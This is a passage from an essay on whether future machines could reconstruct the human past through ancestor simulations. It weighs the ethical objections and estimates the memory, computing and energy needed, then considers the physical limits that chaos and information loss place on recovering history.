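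Yudkowsky has proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that labelled every program "don't know" would be safe but useless. It is hard to design one that can label a model of Anne "definitely not a person" when the model is good enough to predict what she would write.

One defence of ancestor simulations against the moral objection is that most lives are worth living on balance. Most people are glad to be alive in spite of everything, so benevolent simulators might accept the horrors for the sake of all those lives. Pearce answers that unless computing is infinite, every world the simulators run takes the place of another, so they could use the same resources for paradises. He says that we look after children with genetic diseases without setting out to create more of them. He also suspects that we rate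 lives like ours so highly partly because we are used to them.

This reply allows the simulators to leave history exactly as it was. But a faithful replay has to include everyone whose life was not worth living, and those people gain nothing when good outweighs bad in other people's lives.

Someone who wants to bring back the dead, as Turchin does, can argue that a paradise full of new people is no substitute, and that a long and happy afterlife makes up for having to relive one's life. But even if the person who wakes up is the one who died, she never agreed to live that life again.

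Another reply is to replace the victims with stand-ins who feel nothing. Pearce himself asks why simulators would not model their ancestors' behaviour the way we model the weather. If anything that behaves exactly like a human being is conscious, these shadow-people would have to be cruder than the people they replaced. The FAQ suggests that the simulators could run them only when they meet the main characters, or fill in their behaviour from stored statistical patterns. For example, the simulators might run a convincing stand-in for Beddow at church on Sunday but not at home.

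A historian of the parish might hardly notice the difference, but anyone who wanted Beddow himself would have lost him entirely. Stand-ins also do little to spare the people around them. If the simulators replace a dying child but leave her mother conscious, the mother grieves as much as she did the first time. To prevent that, they would have to replace the mother too, and then the people who grieve for her, until hardly anyone in the village was conscious.

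The simulators could instead keep everybody conscious and cut out the worst experiences. Bostrom mentions they might skip part of a person's life and supply false memories of what the person would typically have felt. Turchin proposes something similar for unbearable suffering. Bostrom considers it farfetched that all suffering is a false memory, and adds that people can take the idea seriously only when they are not in pain.

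Giving the person a typical memory in place of an experience makes the reconstruction less accurate, because the memory is not her own. The inaccurate memories would be of the experiences that probably shaped her most. To give her a more accurate memory, the machine might have to work out in detail how she would have reacted, and the surest way to do that is to simulate the experience it was trying to skip. Remembering a painful experience also hurts, and a milder memory would change how she behaved afterwards.

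Changing the events themselves has even greater drawbacks. If the simulators remove a famine, people who died in the real one survive and have children, and within a few generations most of the villagers are people who never existed in the real Myddle. That might not matter to a machine that wanted a good story, but as Bostrom notes in the FAQ, a simulation meant to find out how real civilisations develop loses value if it diverges from them. A machine studying how famine affects politics would have to leave the famine in.

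### Would scruples stop anyone?

Pearce's objection is a good reason not to replay history, but it would stop machines only if they were moved by it. Pearce expects them to be, because he sees understanding what others feel as part of intelligence. In his view, a mind that really knew what it was like to be burned alive as a witch could not decide to make it happen again. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this hope badly misplaced, since a machine could understand pain perfectly without wanting to prevent it.

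The sceptics therefore disagree about what a superintelligence would be like, but together their arguments cover a wide range of minds. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien machines that would mostly have no interest in the human past, while Pearce expects compassionate ones that would be unwilling to repeat it. Neither argument covers a mind that is curious about us and indifferent to our pain, or one that loves the dead and believes they would gain more than they suffered.

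Posthuman motives may also be beyond our understanding, so we cannot rule out that posthumans would have reasons to run ancestor simulations. Pearce replies that in that case we have no grounds for expecting them to do it either. The idea appeals to some humans of the early twenty-first century, but it is only one of an immense number of things that posthumans could do. This is a fair answer to the claim that a typical posthuman would run such simulations. It is a weaker answer to the claim that somebody will, because a few posthumans could choose to run them even if almost all the others did not.

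Bostrom's essay *Why Make a Matrix?* makes the same point about conscience. You might never create a world with as much suffering as ours, but many people do not share your scruples, and some of the worlds they made might look like this one. Humans already experiment on animals that they know can suffer, often out of curiosity. A single mind similarly willing to cause suffering, with enough computing power, could simulate all of human history unless minds that shared Pearce's horror at the idea could stop it. Those minds would have a much stronger reason to look for hidden simulations than minds that merely found them pointless.

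## How much storage, computing and energy it would take

A mind willing to replay all of human history would also need memory to hold the people, processors to run them and energy to power the processors. Moravec thought this would take a negligible share of the machines' resources, and there are enough published figures to check his claim.

### Memory for everyone who has ever lived

At Moravec's 10<sup>18</sup> bits for a person with immediate surroundings, a city of a million people takes 10<sup>24</sup> bits. He counts about 10<sup>56</sup> atoms in the solar system and assumes a memory that uses 100 atoms for each bit:

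10<sup>56</sup> atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit ÷ 10<sup>24</sup> bits per city = 10<sup>30</sup> cities

Nearly all those atoms are hydrogen and helium inside the Sun, which would be hard to build with. But the Earth alone has about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, enough for 10<sup>24</sup> cities. Living cells already store information more densely than the assumed 100 atoms per bit, since a single rung of DNA has about 65 atoms and holds two bits.

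The human past is tiny by comparison. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. The figure is rough, because no population data exist for more than 99% of human existence. At Moravec's 10<sup>15</sup> bits each, their brains would take 1.17 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits, or 1.17 × 10<sup>28</sup> atoms of memory. Made of carbon, this memory would weigh about 230 kg, and at the density of diamond it would fit in a bathtub. With bodies and surroundings included, it would weigh 230 tonnes and fill a cube about four metres on a side.

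Each of these is a snapshot of a person at one instant. A recording of everything a person ever saw, heard and felt would take more storage than the snapshot of the brain. Bostrom estimates that human senses can take in at most about 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second, so fifty years of experience come to 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits. Storing that for 117 billion people would take another 35 tonnes of carbon.

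Present-day brain scans suggest that Moravec's figure for a brain is too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an image of a whole human brain, sharp enough to trace its wiring, would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits, about twenty million times Moravec's figure. A mouse brain would take about one exabyte, roughly 2,000 times less. Recent AI-based compression methods have shrunk such data by up to 128 times, which would still leave a human brain at more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

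However, a brain scan contains much more data than a working model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, so a whole mouse brain takes one or two terabytes, about a millionth of the size of its scan. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons. If each needed as much memory as a mouse's, the total would be 1 to 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, ten to twenty times Moravec's figure, and storing everyone who ever lived would take a few tonnes of carbon instead of 230 kg. Human neurons may need more memory than a mouse's, and nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation has to include. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of many billions before storage became a burden for a civilisation that could use a whole planet.

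Making the scan is currently the expensive part. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the first roundworm wiring diagram and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

### What could the machines leave out?

Machines could save space by compressing what they keep. Lossless compression, which lets them restore every bit, works only on data with regularities. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible files of *n* bits and fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> shorter files, so no lossless method can shorten them all. Any such method shortens fewer than one in a thousand of them by more than ten bits. But information about people compresses well, because people are so much alike.

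A human genome has about three billion letters, which take 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. But any two people's genomes match at roughly 999 letters in every 1,000, so a machine that already holds one reference genome can store another person's as a list of about three million differences. Each entry gives the distance from the previous difference and the new letter, which takes about thirteen bits on average. The whole list takes about five megabytes, 150 times less than the full genome, and the machine can still restore the genome exactly. It needs only one copy of the reference for all 117 billion people.

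This method would probably save less space for brains. A machine could store the regions and cell types that brains share just once, but a person's memories and skills lie in the details that differ from brain to brain. The essay *Simulation Inferences* cites the cryptographer Ralph Merkle's work on recording a brain molecule by molecule. Recording each molecule by how it differs from the previous one roughly halves the storage needed, from 150 bits per molecule to 80, and Merkle thought 50 or fewer was achievable.

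Lossy compression can save far more space than lossless compression because it throws information away, so its designers first have to decide what the data will be used for. JPEG, for example, drops small variations in colour that human eyes hardly notice. It would be a bad format for an animal with sharper colour vision, or for an astronomer looking for a faint star.

The storage needed for a person depends heavily on what is stored. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people add about two bits per second to long-term memory, or a few hundred megabytes over a lifetime. At 500 megabytes each, everything that everyone ever learned would fit in about a gram of carbon. Another estimate assumes one bit for each synapse in the cerebral cortex, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> bits, or about 1.25 terabytes, per person.

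| What the machines keep of each person | Bits per person | Carbon memory for 117 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| What memory tests can detect | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 1 gram |
| One bit per cortical synapse | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.3 kg |
| A brain, by Moravec's estimate | 10<sup>15</sup> | 230 kg |
| A working model, scaled up from the mouse | 1–2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2–5 tonnes |
| A person with surroundings, by Moravec's estimate | 10<sup>18</sup> | 230 tonnes |
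| An uncompressed scan of the brain | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4–5 million tonnes |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of several trillion, though both could be called preserving everybody. An economic historian would need only a few lines about Humphrey Beddow's trade and debts. Someone who wanted to talk to him would need his temper, turns of phrase and habits, most of which would not show up in a memory test. If the aim is for Beddow himself to live again, the machines cannot safely discard anything until it is clear which features of a brain make it his.

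So a machine can rely on the smallest figures only if it already knows what it wants the past for. One that keeps everything in case a use turns up has no basis for deciding what to drop, so it needs the resources listed in one of the table's lower rows. It could probably get them, since even five million tonnes of carbon is less than the weight of coal mined worldwide in a day.

### Running the whole of human history

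A stored brain does nothing until a computer runs it, and Bostrom estimates how much computing a run of all human mental history would take. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, by 30 million seconds in a year, and by 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second for each brain. He gives the result as roughly 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup> operations. The factors actually multiply to

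10<sup>11</sup> × 50 × 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> × (10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) = 1.5 × 10<sup>34</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup>

which is fifteen times higher.

Fifty years each is a high estimate, though. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of human history, because so many children died. Dividing its estimate of births in each period by its assumed birth rate gives about two trillion years of human life in total, compared with Bostrom's five trillion. That lowers the range to about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>36</sup>.

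The computing needed for a single brain is less certain than the number of people. If a human neuron needs as much computing as Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a mouse neuron, a human brain needs between 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, around the top of Bostrom's range. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> if one operation means one firing of a neuron or synapse, and more if it means the release or binding of a single signalling molecule. Bostrom expects that a computer could use fewer operations than these counts, because much of the brain's activity probably compensates for noisy and unreliable cells.

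Bostrom cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. He also cites a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a processor that would do 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply. Matching the planet-mass computer's speed would take 10<sup>21</sup> of these processors, which would fill about a millionth of the Earth's volume.

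Bostrom concludes that the planet-sized computer could run all of human history using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. With his multiplication corrected, the most demanding case takes fifteen millionths. This error makes little difference to his argument, which he says would not be much affected by errors of several orders of magnitude.

Today's computers fall far short of this. *Natural Intelligence* puts their combined speed worldwide at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, the same as one of Drexler's sugar cubes. At that rate they would need between 475,000 and 475 million years to run all of human history. They could run between ten thousand and ten million brains in real time, which would be enough for Myddle, but nobody knows how to write the program.

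Zanichelli and colleagues find that the main bottlenecks in simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips, rather than raw processing speed. Bostrom had thought memory would be no more of a constraint than processing power. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain in real time, but its 288 gigabytes of memory hold less than a third of the model.

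### How much energy would a replay use?

The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who tested people's memory) showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The cell becomes more orderly, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly, and they do so by absorbing heat. The least energy that this takes is

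*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 27 °C the minimum is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. At the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, it is about a hundred times lower.

If each operation erases one bit, the 1.5 × 10<sup>37</sup> operations in the highest corrected figure for human history would take at least 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt nuclear reactor produces that much energy in about sixteen months, and the Sun in a tenth of a nanosecond.

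*Natural Intelligence* estimates that computers today average about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per joule, so each operation uses some 35 billion times the Landauer minimum. The best AI chips are more efficient, but at this average the replay would take 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in four seconds, but the reactor would have to run for 48 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe.

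Real operations usually erase many bits, so no ordinary computer would get close to the minimum. But a computer can avoid most of this energy use by computing reversibly, so that it could run backwards and recover its earlier states. It then erases very few bits, though it still has to erase some to correct errors. Living brains show that today's chips are far from as efficient as possible. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so Bostrom's hundred billion people used about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules to think all their thoughts the first time. Today's computers would need half a million times as much in the most demanding case.

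Heat is a more serious problem for the planet-sized computer than the amount of energy it needs. At the Landauer minimum for room temperature, 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second would release 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> watts, more than 10,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A compact ball the size of the Earth would have to be at about 2,900 °C to radiate this heat away. At that temperature, erasing each bit would take about ten times as much energy, which would heat the ball further, until it was hotter than the surface of the Sun. The builders would have to spread the material out in thin sheets or run the computer much more slowly. Running slowly would not harm a replay, because the people inside would not notice.

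### Detail only where somebody looks

Bostrom's total is almost entirely for simulating brains. He argues that simulating the surroundings would take little computing because the machines need only enough detail to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. They can leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior and include only the observable features of distant stars. When someone is about to look through a microscope, the machines can detect this from the person's brain and fill in the details in time. If someone notices an error, the machines can edit that person's memory or rerun the last few seconds to avoid it.

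A video game saves computing by drawing only the walls that the player sees, as Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*. They define a simulation as something that gives an observer the same experience as the real thing with less computing than the observer would expect.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, object that Bostrom confuses the size of the answer with the work of finding it. Human senses may take in only 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second, but the machines have to work out the right bits, and these must be consistent with what everybody else sees and with the laws of physics. A perfectly played game of chess has only three possible results, they write, and that does not make chess easy to solve. They add a factor *C* for the cost of the environment relative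 to the cost of the minds, so that the total becomes

total cost = cost of the minds × (1 + *C*)

Nobody has a good estimate of *C*. But even if the surroundings took a million times as much computing as the brains, the planet-sized computer could run all of history in fifteen seconds in the most demanding case. *C* would have to be far larger than that for the objection to rule out a replay.

The size of *C* depends on what the simulation is for. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect simulations built for tourism or games to use simplified physics. They argue that serious research would need a world much more like the real one, because otherwise its findings would not apply to reality. They think the best compromise is a simulation that varies its level of detail, using simple physics while nobody is paying attention and full physics when somebody runs an experiment.

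Simulating only what people observe works better for an invented village than for a real one. Nobody in Myddle in 1700 saw the bacteria in a well, but those bacteria could kill a child and so change who lived in the parish fifty years later. If the burial register records the child's death, the machines can add the illness to the simulation directly. But if they are running an experiment to find out what would have happened after a wetter summer, there is no register to copy from, so they must model the bacteria at least roughly, even though no one is looking at them.

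Simulated people can also increase the computing needed by building computers of their own. Bostrom says the host machines might have to simulate these computers down to individual logic elements, since their users can check the results. All the world's computers today do about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, whereas eight billion brains do at least 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so simulating the computers would add about 0.1% if each of their operations took one host operation. Simulating every logic element could take thousands of times more, and Bostrom accepts that simulated computers might eventually need more computing than simulated brains. The host machines could avoid the problem by ending the replay before the people inside built too many computers.

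### Neurons or atoms

Imitating old video game machines more accurately takes far more computing power. According to *Simulation Inferences*, an early program that imitated the Nintendo Entertainment System ran on a 25 MHz processor, but it was inaccurate and some games had to be altered to work with it. A much more faithful one needs a 1,600 MHz processor. A program that imitates each transistor in *Pong*, a 1972 arcade game with two bats and a ball, produces at most ten frames per second on a 3,000 MHz processor, which is too slow to play properly.

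Simulating a brain atom by atom would take far more computing. A human brain has about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> atoms. Simulations of moving molecules usually advance about a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds) at a time, because atoms vibrate so quickly. Even at one operation per atom per step, which is far too few, a brain would take 1.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations per second. At that rate, the planet-sized computer could run seven brains at once, compared with at least 10<sup>25</sup> simulated at the level of neurons.

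Moravec's idea of tracing atomic events backward in time covered the world as well as the brain. On the same assumptions, one second of the Earth's history would take at least 10<sup>65</sup> operations. The planet-sized computer would need 10<sup>23</sup> seconds to do them, over 200,000 times the age of the universe. At the Landauer minimum for room temperature, the computation would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 24 billion years.

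Storage is also a problem. *Simulation Inferences* mentions an encoding that takes 24.5 bits per atom. If storing each bit takes 100 atoms of memory, a single snapshot of every atom in the Earth would need as many atoms as 2,450 Earths contain. The planets of the solar system together have about 450 times the Earth's mass.

The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that the laws of physics limit a one-kilogram computer to 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. An Earth's mass of computers at that limit would be fast enough to simulate the Earth's atoms as little balls, but nobody knows how to build even one. Real atoms obey quantum mechanics, which makes them much harder to simulate. To describe 300 interacting quantum particles exactly, each with two possible states, an ordinary computer may need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, far more than any memory could hold. *The Search for Technosignatures*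 (2026) cites Ringel and Kovrizhin, who found it exponentially difficult to simulate an effect in which electrons confined to a thin layer act collectively in a magnetic field. Bostrom replies that the machines could use quantum computers, which would avoid this exponential growth. But a quantum computer that used at least one atom to represent each atom of the Earth would be at least as big as the Earth.

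No machine that known physics tells us how to build could replay history exactly, atom by atom. Such a replay would be necessary only if minds depended on their individual atoms, or if the machines had to recover the past by simulating its atoms backwards in time. Bostrom assumes that chemistry below the scale of a synapse affects experience only through its effect on the brain's computations. If he is right, the machines can replace that chemistry with a summary of what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the level of detail a simulated mind needs as an open question that only experiments can settle. They list supporting cells, hormones and the spread of signalling molecules among the details that might matter.

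### Vazza's estimate and the replies

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate even our planet. He starts from a limit that physicists derived from the study of black holes. A body with total energy *E* and radius *R* can contain at most

*I* = 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits

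where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. He assumes that a simulation has to store this maximum, and then uses the Landauer limit to find how much energy that takes at the temperature of empty space. He considers three cases. In two of them the simulation is accurate down to the Planck length, 1.6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> cm, at which present theories of space and time are expected to fail.

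| What the simulation covers | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy to store them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | Planck length | 3.5 × 10<sup>124</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> times the energy of the visible universe |
| The Earth | Planck length | 9.8 × 10<sup>74</sup> | The entire mass of a globular star cluster, turned into energy |
| The Earth | 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> cm | 1.65 × 10<sup>51</sup> | The Sun's output for two minutes |

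Vazza's third case is a low-resolution Earth. He bases its smallest detail on neutrinos, particles that pass through the planet and that physicists have detected at very high energies. He argues that a coarser simulation would get these observations wrong. An advanced civilisation might be able to supply the energy required, equal to two minutes of sunlight, so his objection here is about speed. A neutrino crosses the smallest detail in 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> seconds, and the simulation has to update every bit that often. Vazza assumes the simulators have the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a tiny black hole, and finds that it would take 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> seconds to simulate one second. He converts the lower figure to 14 million years, but it is about 1.3 million. The upper figure is about 100 million years.

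The arithmetic slip doesn't affect his conclusion, but his idea of low resolution does. His smallest detail is about a hundred million times smaller than a proton, and he requires that detail everywhere, all the time, including in rock that nobody will ever see. In the FAQ, Bostrom answers that critiques of this kind "miss the point", because a simulation doesn't have to be complete. Edge and Brown (2026) replied in the same journal with a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. A companion essay, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, sets out their argument that the simulators have to produce experiences, and that a neutrino matters only when a detector registers it. *Astrophysical Constraints ... from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint from March 2026, compares such a simulation to the immune system,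 which copes with a vast range of possible threats without preparing fully for all of them.

Vazza anticipated part of this and accepts that simulating a single person's experience would run into no obvious physical limit. But he thinks that once many people share a world and do experiments in it, the simulators would soon have to return to a detailed model of the whole planet to keep everyone's observations consistent. Simulism fairly objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. It also quotes an estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second, and suggests that experience may take little computing to produce. The chess objection applies here too, because a small output can take a great deal of computing.

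In an April 2026 Mastodon post, Vazza (2026) joked that both sides could go on telling each other "you miss the point" forever. He stood by his result and explained that he had tested only the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

Vazza's earlier work shows how much the information a simulation needs depends on its purpose. He calculated that about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits are enough to describe statistically how the galaxies of the observable universe formed their present web. His figure for a complete simulation of that universe has 108 more zeros. He doesn't regard the statistical description as a substitute for the complete simulation. It isn't one for a physicist who wants every particle, but it might be all that a historian of galaxies needs.

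His neutrino test is even less of an obstacle to replaying most of the human past. Physicists first detected neutrinos in the 1950s, and didn't detect the very energetic ones he uses until this century. In 1700 the best microscopes had a single lens and could just show bacteria, and probably no one in Myddle owned one. The machines would need very fine physical detail only for the last century or so, and then mainly in laboratories.

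### The cost of finding the right history

All these totals are for running history once. To recreate the real past, machines would also have to work out which possible history was the real one, and that search could take much more computing than the final run. In the most demanding case, the planet-sized computer can run about 67,000 complete human histories per second, or two trillion a year. Two trillion is about 2<sup>41</sup>, so if the machines tried every combination of unknown facts in turn, they could settle only 41 yes-or-no questions in a year, and settling 51 would take about a thousand years.

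A sensible AI would settle unrelated questions separately instead of testing every combination of answers. If Beddow's debt to his landlord had no bearing on whether his neighbour's barn burned down, it could test each question on its own, and 41 such independent questions would take 82 short tests instead of two trillion long ones. It would also simulate just one street or one week wherever that was enough. It would need to try every combination when many unknown facts affect one another and the surviving evidence reflects only their joint result, as when a single line in a parish account book depends on a dozen people's decisions. Better methods can reduce this work and faster computers can get through more of it, but neither can show which of two histories is true if both fit all the evidence equally well.

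## Whether enough of the past survives to be rebuilt

Moravec's machines could determine which of two histories was true without relying on documents. In Platt's account, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, they would "reconstruct human society in every detail" by tracing atomic events backward in time. They would measure the position and motion of today's atoms, then run the laws of physics in reverse to reconstruct the Myddle of 1700, including everything Gough left out. No known computer could trace the whole Earth this way. Even with unlimited computing, the method works only if the machines can infer the past from the present state of the world.

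### Why the information survives in principle

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the past as easily as the future. Sober and Steel (2013) point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* that calculating the past requires more than determinism. The laws must also be one-to-one, so that no two pasts lead to the same present. Otherwise, even perfect knowledge of the present might not show which past produced it.

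The basic laws of physics seem to meet this condition. Newton's equations work equally well in both directions, and Wolfson (2025), in *Quantum Inaccessibility*, stresses that quantum mechanics conserves information exactly as long as nothing outside disturbs the system. Suppose someone in Myddle burned a letter. The ash, smoke, heat and firelight, taken together, would still differ from what any other letter would have left. If every particle reversed its motion, the letter would re-form. (On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, measurements have random outcomes that no equation can undo, so the information would not all survive even in principle.)

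*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) argues that if the laws of physics are deterministic, a mind that really existed has a much shorter description than an arbitrary human mind, which takes an enormous number of bits to describe. The shorter description consists of a program for the laws of physics and directions to the place and time where the mind occurred. This is encouraging for reconstruction, but the program has to generate the whole history of the universe, which would not fit in any real computer's memory. Someone would also have to find Humphrey Beddow in that history before they could write the short directions to him.

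### Light that nobody can overtake

Some of the physical evidence of the past has already left Earth. Light that bounced off Myddle's roofs in 1700 is now about 326 light years away, and nothing that starts from Earth can catch up with it.

Such light can occasionally come back. In 2008 Krause and colleagues recorded light from a stellar explosion that people had watched in 1572. This light had taken a longer route, reflecting off a distant dust cloud. But an exploding star can be as bright as a whole galaxy, whereas a square kilometre of sunlit village reflects roughly 200 million watts, or 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> particles of light per second. After 326 light years these particles are so spread out that a one-square-metre mirror would catch about one every 3,000 years, and would then have to reflect it back to Earth.

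Even tiny gaps of this kind make backward tracing fail. Hammett, a plasma physicist, cites a textbook exercise in which leaving out the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the visible universe makes the calculated paths of air molecules completely wrong after about 60 collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in about a hundred-millionth of a second.

### How fast the errors grow

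The electron matters because collisions magnify small differences. In a chaotic system, an initial error *ε* grows over a time *T* to roughly

*δ* = *ε e*<sup>Λ*T*</sup>

where Λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, illustrates this with a billiard table four metres square that has a round post in the middle. He calculated the path of a ball twice, making the post's radius 10<sup>−35</sup> metres larger the second time. That is roughly the Planck length, the finest detail in Vazza's calculations. The two paths had visibly separated by the thirtieth bounce off the post, which took nine seconds at 20 metres per second.

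Air is much worse. At room temperature a molecule collides about five billion times per second. When one molecule strikes another slightly off the expected point, it leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and by the next collision it is further off still. Givental estimates the magnification at up to 300 per collision and uses a cautious figure of 10. Λ is then 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × ln 10, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> per second. An error of one Planck length reaches a metre after

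*T* = ln(10<sup>35</sup>) / (1.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> seconds

which is 35 collisions. After only 25, the error is as large as a molecule, so the calculation has the molecule hitting the wrong neighbour.

Better measurements hardly help, because each additional decimal place takes the calculation back only one more collision. To rewind the air in Beddow's cottage by one second, the machines would need each molecule's position to five billion decimal places. To get back to 1700, they would need about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> decimal places. Even at 100 atoms per bit, recording one molecule's position that precisely would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> atoms.

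Wolfson proves that, for a broad class of quantum systems, nearby states become indistinguishable at the same rate forward and backward in time, so reversing the motion does not make errors shrink. Chaotic motion stretches a cloud of possible states along some directions and squeezes it along others, until the differences between states are finer than quantum mechanics allows anyone to measure. Wolfson estimates that nitrogen at room temperature reaches this point in about a billionth of a second. The exact reversed state still exists as a solution of the equations, but no physical operation can distinguish it from nearby states.

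Givental goes further and argues that the mechanical universe may not have had a definite past, because positions have no exact values. Wolfson thinks all the information still exists but is inaccessible. The disagreement matters for the philosophy of time, but in either case a machine could not find out what Beddow said in his cottage.

### What can be run backward

Errors grow far more slowly in some motions. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but an error in them takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so over 326 years it grows by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Machines can therefore work out the phase of the Moon over Myddle on any night in 1700, as astronomers already can.

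In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) tested whether simulations of three equal masses falling towards one another from rest could be reversed. They ran 1,212 starting arrangements forward until one body escaped, then backward to see whether the original arrangement returned. At roughly the precision of ordinary scientific computing, about half failed. Greater precision made many of these reversible, but the number of failures fell slowly. For three giant black holes starting about three light years apart without overall rotation, they estimated that up to 5% of cases would need accuracy finer than the Planck length to reverse. The rest would be reversible in principle.

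Large, isolated objects in empty space are the best candidates for backward tracing. A village is a very poor candidate, because its people breathe air, digest food and talk to one another. Weather is somewhere in between. Hammett notes that butterflies flapping their wings cannot make it snow in New York in July, though they might make it rain on six days instead of seven. Machines could work out what July was usually like in Myddle, but would need a diary to establish whether it rained on a particular Sunday.

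An event may even have changed everything that followed without leaving usable evidence. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, by the philosopher Brett Park, uses the butterfly effect to distinguish dependence from evidence, which people usually confuse. A tornado may depend on a butterfly's wingbeat long ago, in the sense that it would probably not have happened otherwise. But a different wingbeat could just as easily have led to a tornado, so we can't learn anything about the butterfly from the tornado. Myddle's present population might similarly depend on a remark somebody made in 1700, and no study of the population would reveal the remark.

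Very stable systems lose information about their past too. A ball released anywhere on the rim of a bowl settles at the bottom, so its final position does not show where it started. The physicists Vural and Rupprecht could best infer a system's earlier states right at the transition from order to chaos, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame physicists explore how well we can know the past*.

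### Traces that turn into heat

Speech shows how quickly a trace can become too faint to read. A person talking normally emits about ten millionths of a watt of sound, so a three-second remark carries about 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> joules. The walls and air of a room soon absorb it as heat. If all of it stayed in 30 cubic metres of air, each molecule would gain on average about 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> joules, or one part in 150 billion of the energy it already had. The words would survive only in tiny correlations among about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> molecules, each colliding billions of times per second. In a real cottage, the heat also leaks through the walls, and much of it eventually leaves the Earth as infrared light, out of reach like the reflected sunlight.

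A remark written in a letter lasts as long as the paper does. The ink stays in place because its particles are bound to a solid, and a reader can make out the words without tracking individual atoms. An AI trying to reconstruct the past should therefore look for things that have kept their shape, as archaeologists and historians already do.

### No amount of thinking adds information

Superintelligent machines would read these traces better than people can, but there is a limit to what they could learn. Sober and Steel explain it with a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much, on average, observing one thing tells you about another. It is zero if the two are independent. The data processing inequality concerns a chain in which an early event *D* influences a later state *P*, and *D* can affect a still later state *E* only through *P*. In that case

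*I*(*E*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *D*)

so *E* cannot contain more information about *D* than *P* does. If *D* is Beddow's life, *P* is everything that survives of it, and *E* is a machine's reconstruction, then no cleverness in getting from *P* to *E* can add anything about Beddow. General knowledge of cobblers does not get round this, because it is part of the surviving evidence too.

Suppose a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Beddow paid his rent, passes from one clerk to the next, and each clerk has a 10% chance of copying it wrongly. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the information falls with each copy as follows.

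| Copies made | Chance that the final answer is wrong | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 |

After ten copies, the answer is little better than a coin toss. Sober and Steel cite a theorem that information about the past decays exponentially like this in any process that has fixed probabilities of change and can eventually get from any state to any other.

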